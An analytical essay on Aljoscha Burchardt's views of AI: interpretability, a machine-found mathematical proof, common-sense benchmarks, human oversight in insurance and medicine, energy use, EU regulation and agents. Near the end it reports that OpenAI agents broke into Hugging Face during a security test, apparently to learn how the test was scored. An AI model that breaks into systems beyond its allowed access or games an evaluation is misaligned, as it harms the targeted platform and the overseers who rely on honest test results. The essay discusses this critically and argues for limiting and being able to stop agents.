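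The findings count strongly against the idea that models only rearrange words based on surface patterns. They don't completely answer the octopus argument, since a component for Texas may reflect only how people write about Texas. They are also limited because Anthropic was examining its own product, and its researchers reported that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

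### A proof that no human had found

In 2017 Ebert suggested to Burchardt that machines were basically copying human behaviour. That description doesn't fit a result that Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades.

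The question is whether certain transformations always leave some part of a space in place. When a globe turns, almost every point moves, but the line through the poles stays where it is. In mathematical terms, a transformation T of a space H has an invariant subspace M if T sends every point of M to a point of M:

T(M) ⊆ M, where M is neither the zero point alone nor the whole of H

Such a subspace always exists if H uses complex numbers and has a finite number of dimensions, at least two. The equation det(T − λI) = 0 then has a solution λ, which gives a line whose vectors T simply multiplies by λ. This argument doesn't work in infinitely many dimensions. The open question concerned bounded linear operators, a well-behaved kind of transformation, on a standard infinite-dimensional space called a separable complex Hilbert space. M also had to be closed, meaning that it contains its limit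 points.

Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator without any such subspace. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

The proof is mainly evidence about performance, and on that question it is decisive. The problem was still open, so the model had no accepted solution to copy. The model also gave reasons in its proof, which Burchardt's translation system could not do. The proof makes it very likely that the model has useful internal representations, although a proof explains why a theorem is true, not how its discoverer arrived at it. It is not evidence of experience, since the proof checkers also handled every step correctly and hardly anyone would say that they felt anything.

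The result doesn't refute his claim about artists either. Finding the counterexample was creative in the ordinary sense of producing something new and valuable, but a proof is right or wrong regardless of the reader's culture, while the success of a joke or metaphor depends on its audience.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

Burchardt singled out common sense, and a system that solves a famous problem may still get something simple wrong. Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google tested this in *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86 per cent.

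The size of this fall says something about the errors. If a model failed on the same 3 per cent of questions every time, its score would stay at 97 per cent however often somebody asked. If its slips were random and independent, it would get a question right five times in a row with a probability of

0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86

Five is an illustration, not the study's actual number of tries, but it shows how small, scattered slips can add up to a drop of this size. Some slips may come from the random choice of tokens, which is weak evidence about understanding. Failures on variants matter more, because a child who has grasped what a dog is doesn't lose the concept when somebody rephrases the question. The combined score doesn't separate the two causes.

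On performance, the exam contradicts Burchardt's claim of a "really big" gap for most everyday questions, but it supports the smaller claim that machine common sense is less reliable than it looks. The 86 per cent figure probably makes the problem look worse than it is in ordinary use, because the researchers based their questions on ones that some model had already got wrong. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text. The most persistent weakness was therefore visual perception, which is close to the awareness of surroundings that Burchardt had asked for in 2017.

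## What does he think language models are good for, and what should people expect of them?

Burchardt recommends language models for work that people can check, and he wants people to keep the final say. He already saw AI this way before ChatGPT. In his slides, Burchardt (2019) describes "weak AI", meaning systems built for particular tasks, as technologies that help people reach their goals, and he emphasizes collaboration between people and machines, not competition.

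### Uses for a chatbot

Burchardt wrote on his slides in May 2024 that ChatGPT is neither an oracle nor a truth machine. He listed its first obvious uses as joining ready-made blocks of text, checking or shortening drafts, translating, summarising, sorting texts into categories, preparing replies and mapping out unfamiliar topics.

He demonstrated a chatbot by using it to plan a workshop at the German government's press office. He had it draft the agenda, then asked for a shorter keynote and a longer lunch. He also asked for a registration page where attendees could say whether they were vegetarian, a letter for an employee who wanted to get out of the workshop, and another for one who was keen to attend.

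Most of these tasks are fairly safe, because the user knows what the text should achieve and can see whether it does. Getting an overview of an unfamiliar topic is riskier, since the user knows too little to notice an invented fact. Summaries are somewhere in between, because anyone can check one against the original, but doing so uses up much of the time saved.

Many people use ChatGPT in the way Burchardt warned against. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, users increasingly want information and advice from it rather than finished texts. The main uses of chatbots in Germany include quick answers, fact checks and health questions.

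### The insurer that decided by address

In 2017, before ChatGPT, Burchardt gave Ebert his best example of why people must supervise machines. He described a large insurance company that had recorded hundreds of features of its applicants, such as their income and living conditions. The company trained an algorithm on its employees' past decisions, which it learned to reproduce quite well. The company checked how the algorithm did this only later, and found that it used a single feature, the applicant's location, so people from poor neighbourhoods tended to be turned down.

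A high success rate can hide such a rule. Suppose 1,000 people apply, half of them from a wealthy district and half from a poor one:

| District | Applicants | Accepted by employees | Accepted by address alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy | 500 | 450 | 500 |
| Poor | 500 | 50 | 0 |

The address rule matches the employees' decisions in 900 of 1,000 cases. But it rejects all 50 people from the poor district whom the employees would have accepted.

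Burchardt concluded that machines need human control, especially when they make individual decisions that could be problematic. Computer scientists call this a "human in the loop", meaning that a person checks or decides before a machine's output takes effect. It might not have helped much in this case, because the pattern only shows up across many decisions, and an employee reviewing one rejection at a time would probably have noticed nothing odd. The algorithm had also learned from employees, who may already have treated poor districts unfairly. The story is therefore an even better argument for regular audits than for human review of each decision. Burchardt heard it from someone at the company, which he didn't name, so nobody can check the details.

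### Doctors working with AI

In 2017 he also used the example of cancer screening, where he said a dermatologist can combine what an algorithm has learned from thousands of birthmarks with a full diagnosis. In *Ethische KI in einer unmoralischen Welt?*, Burchardt (2024) showed how such teamwork can also fail. He presented an experiment in which AI identified patients at risk better than doctors did. Junior doctors improved when they used the AI, but senior doctors got worse. He did not name the study or say how many doctors took part, so it is hard to say how much the result proves.

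The slides also quote participants. One doctor found it tiring to have to actively decide against the computer every time. A patient said that AI is an object and can't be responsible, so the doctor always gets the blame. Burchardt warned that people could be reduced to a "Haftungsknecht", someone there mainly to carry the liability.

In 2017 he had described the opposite problem, that translators who saw one stupid mistake lost confidence in the machine, even if its next hundred sentences were perfect. Both reactions are plausible, since people distrust obvious errors and accept answers that look right. Language models now make few obvious errors, so too much trust is probably the bigger danger.

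The experiment also found that doctors and AI partly identified different patients, which is why a team could in principle do better than either. Suppose 100 patients are at risk. The AI finds 80 of them and the doctor 70, including 60 whom both find. Together they could find

80 + 70 − 60 = 90

A doctor who simply follows the AI finds only 80, and one who overrules it in the wrong cases may find fewer.

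A Swedish trial with about 106,000 women shows that a well-designed arrangement can work. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared radiologists who used AI with the usual two radiologists who did not. The software rated the risk in each set of images and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the images, and two read those with the highest risk. The trial was mainly designed to check that AI would not lead to more cancers being diagnosed between screenings, and it did not. A secondary measure was the share of cancers found at screening, as opposed to those diagnosed before the next one:

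with AI: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%

without AI: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

The two groups were almost the same size, and false alarms did not increase. Interim results had also shown that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. However, radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, while only 11 fewer appeared between screenings, and that second difference could be due to chance. Some of the additional cancers might have been found at the next screening anyway, or never have caused harm.

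The trial supports Burchardt's case for AI under human control, although it reduced that control by having one person instead of two look at most of the images. It also tested a specialised image program, so its results provide little evidence about ChatGPT.

### Jobs and whole tasks

DW News asked Burchardt which jobs ChatGPT would replace, but Digital Rosh's summary doesn't include his answer. The podcast's episode descriptions at My Podcast Data mostly show AI being used where workers are scarce or human senses reach their limits. For example, a robot paints walls and ceilings because customers can't find a painter, and software in factories inspects metal and plastic surfaces that are too complex for the eye to judge reliably. The descriptions include the question of whether the fear of losing jobs is justified, but don't give Burchardt's view.

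The episode on psychotherapy covers the use where it is hardest to keep a human in the loop. People with depression often wait months for treatment, so a therapy chatbot is worth considering when the alternative may be no help at all. But a patient who writes to a chatbot at night reads the reply before any therapist can check it. A clinic can review conversations afterwards or have the software alert someone in an emergency, but both give it less control than checking each reply first.

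In a 2025 interview with the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, the labour market researcher Britta Matthes gave some support to the view of AI as a helper. She had hardly ever seen firms use AI to replace people on her visits to German companies. She did find systematic use in banks, health insurers, and law and translation offices. But AI agents have become much more capable since the interview.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested more recent models on its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level in analysing a data centre. Measured against the employee standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled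 to pick out the key findings.

These tasks were much harder than Burchardt's letters and agendas. A draft that reaches 82 per cent can still save an expert a lot of time, but somebody has to recognise what is missing. The models also rated their own output above better human work, so having a model check itself is not a good substitute for an expert.

### Energy and small models

In his 2025 interview with the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, Burchardt said that people have a feeling for how much energy a bath or a car journey takes, but no such "compass" for digital services. His example was a Netflix film watched while cooking, which he said uses an enormous amount of water and electricity. Rough figures put that in perspective:

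| Activity | Energy |
|---|---|
| Heating 150 litres of bath water by 30 °C | 5.2 kWh |
| Streaming a two-hour film | 0.15 kWh |
| One typical text question to Google's Gemini | 0.00024 kWh |

The streaming figure comes from the International Energy Agency's *The carbon footprint of streaming video* (2020), and the Gemini figure from *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), by Elsworth and colleagues at Google. One bath takes as much energy as about 34 films or 22,000 questions, so Burchardt's example was badly chosen, although it illustrates his point that people misjudge digital consumption. The Gemini figure is Google's own and leaves out training. An agent that works for hours uses far more energy than a single question.

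Burchardt thinks AI, like road building, is sometimes worth the energy it uses and sometimes not. The foundation's editors contrast him with Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the Swiss language model Apertus. They say Schlag argues that AI will save more resources than it uses. In his own interview, Schlag makes a different claim, that AI's energy use is tiny compared with its benefits. He says that the supercomputer in Lugano at full load uses about as much power as two trains at full speed, and that a country uses over a million times more than training a model does.

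That last comparison is wrong. Switzerland uses about 57 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or on average

57,000 gigawatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 6.5 gigawatts

This is only 650 times as much as a 10-megawatt supercomputer. Schlag himself expects training to need computers in the gigawatt range, and the foundation mentions 10 gigawatts of data centres planned by OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. At full load, those would draw more power than Switzerland does on average. His reassurance therefore fits a model like Apertus much better than the largest American ones. Neither he nor Burchardt estimates how much energy AI saves elsewhere, so we can't tell from their interviews whether it saves more than it uses.

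Burchardt's practical advice is to ask first whether a task needs a large model at all. An ordinary search may be enough, or a small model made for the purpose. The memory such a model needs is easy to estimate:

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, while one with 3 billion at 8 bits takes up 3 gigabytes and can run on a phone. Schlag agrees that companies rarely need research-level knowledge and that small models can do very well with access to databases. But he adds that developers often get the best small models by using a large one to train them, so somebody still has to build the large model.

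Burchardt also regretted that when ChatGPT fails, companies don't think of trying something on a small scale with DFKI or the Fraunhofer research institutes. DFKI, his employer, depends on such projects for income, so it benefits from this recommendation. People outside DFKI also support his general point about small models, including Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI in Deggendorf, who mentions that such models have advantages for data protection.

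### Data centres and Europe

Burchardt is sceptical of Europe's plans for huge data centres. He says that at first they are only a stimulus programme "for Nvidia and concrete", though he doesn't call them wrong. To lead in technology, Europe would also need data, talent and customers.

The EU's special envoy for industrial AI puts far more weight on computing power. According to *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (EUbusiness 2026), the envoy wants to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 per cent by 2030 and warns that the continent will otherwise fall further behind. Schlag, too, considers computing power the main advantage of the big American companies. Their argument is strong for training a leading model, because talent and data are of little use without machines to train on.

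Burchardt's argument is stronger for companies that only want to use AI. Matthes saw firms that still manage their warehouses with paper lists. Such a firm can't use a data centre to find out when a spare part is about to run out, because the information isn't in a computer. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Burchardt accepts that Europe needs large models of its own, and the envoy wants to concentrate on particular sectors such as health and manufacturing.

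In June 2026 Burchardt was still optimistic, especially about Europe, according to MCML's *Does Europe Have Anything Else to Say About AI, Aljoscha Burchardt?* (2026). He said that AI mainly exposes existing weaknesses in administration, business and healthcare, and he hoped people and machines would find new solutions together instead of digitising old procedures. The summary gives no reason why he expects Europe in particular to manage this.

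### Regulation and trust

Burchardt told the foundation in passing that the EU's AI Act shares the "monolithic" view of AI that he wants to get away from. This is a weak criticism of the law as a whole. The Act sets stricter rules for riskier uses, which the law professor Rolf Schwartmann praises in the same publication. It also singles out the largest general-purpose models, presuming a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common rule of thumb multiplies parameters by training tokens and by six. For the model behind the original ChatGPT, that gives

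6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³

or about a thirtieth of the threshold. Burchardt may have meant that the Act pays too little attention to differences in technical design.

But his own insurance story shows why a system's design shouldn't decide everything, since an algorithm that used a single feature could still exclude a whole neighbourhood. The Act classes systems that assess people for life or health insurance as high-risk, however simple they are, and requires human oversight. It also addresses the problem from his medical slides by requiring that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on it.

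He also questioned the term "trustworthy AI" in June 2026, but the MCML summary doesn't include his reasons. His June 2024 slides suggest he may have objected that "trustworthy" attributes a human quality to a machine. In them, Burchardt listed phrases such as "the system decides" as metaphors and recalled Eliza, a simple chatbot from 1966, under the heading "attribution". If that was his objection, it concerned the word more than the EU guidelines behind it, which include the human oversight he has called for since 2017.

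### Skills and retiring workers

Human oversight only works if people stay good enough at the task to notice mistakes. Burchardt therefore asked in 2025 which skills people should keep when ChatGPT can pick out the contentious points in any document. A company could have employees do some of this work themselves, even when the machine is faster.

He also worried that many workers will soon retire and take with them what they know about customers, procedures and the interpretation of laws. He sees AI as a chance to pass this knowledge on to new processes that combine people and machines. Otherwise, he warned, every company will have the same knowledge and none will stand out. He had already called the introduction of AI a "project for a generation" in his May 2024 slides.

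The proposal is sensible but difficult to carry out, because much of this knowledge is implicit, like knowing how to swim. An experienced clerk can write down a rule fairly easily but may struggle to explain why one customer's complaint seems suspicious. Companies would therefore need to record real cases and let younger colleagues work alongside the older ones before they leave.

### Catastrophic risk and agents

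In his documented interviews, slides and columns, Burchardt does not say whether AI could cause a catastrophe or mention the March 2023 open letter that called on laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. One podcast episode linked to an article about superintelligent machines that people could not control, but only in the light-hearted item "What the KI?!".

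Burchardt's views can't be inferred from his colleagues' opinions. Georg Rehm, also at DFKI, dismissed the letter in 2023 as "nothing but hype". Daniel Sonntag, a scientific director there, told Müller in *We’re Deploying Systems Faster Than We Can Build Safeguards* that companies are deploying highly capable systems faster than society can establish safeguards and oversight.

In June 2024, Burchardt asked whether there is an "ethical use of chainsaws", presumably to suggest that moral responsibility lies with the person using the tool. The comparison works well for a chatbot that drafts a letter, but less well for an agent, which, unlike a chainsaw, can choose what to do. In a serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. About 700 agents took part, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. METR, an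 organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

It still makes sense to call agents tools when assigning responsibility, since only people and companies can answer for the damage agents cause. But the word is now misleading about how people control them, because the user sets a goal and the agent chooses the steps, often too many for anyone to check. Someone who needs ten seconds to approve a step can approve 360 an hour, while ten agents that each take 100 steps an hour produce 1,000. Burchardt's column about the magic pens anticipated this problem by describing a university whose staff check their agents less and less. Besides approving single steps, people must limit in advance what agents can reach and be able to stop them.
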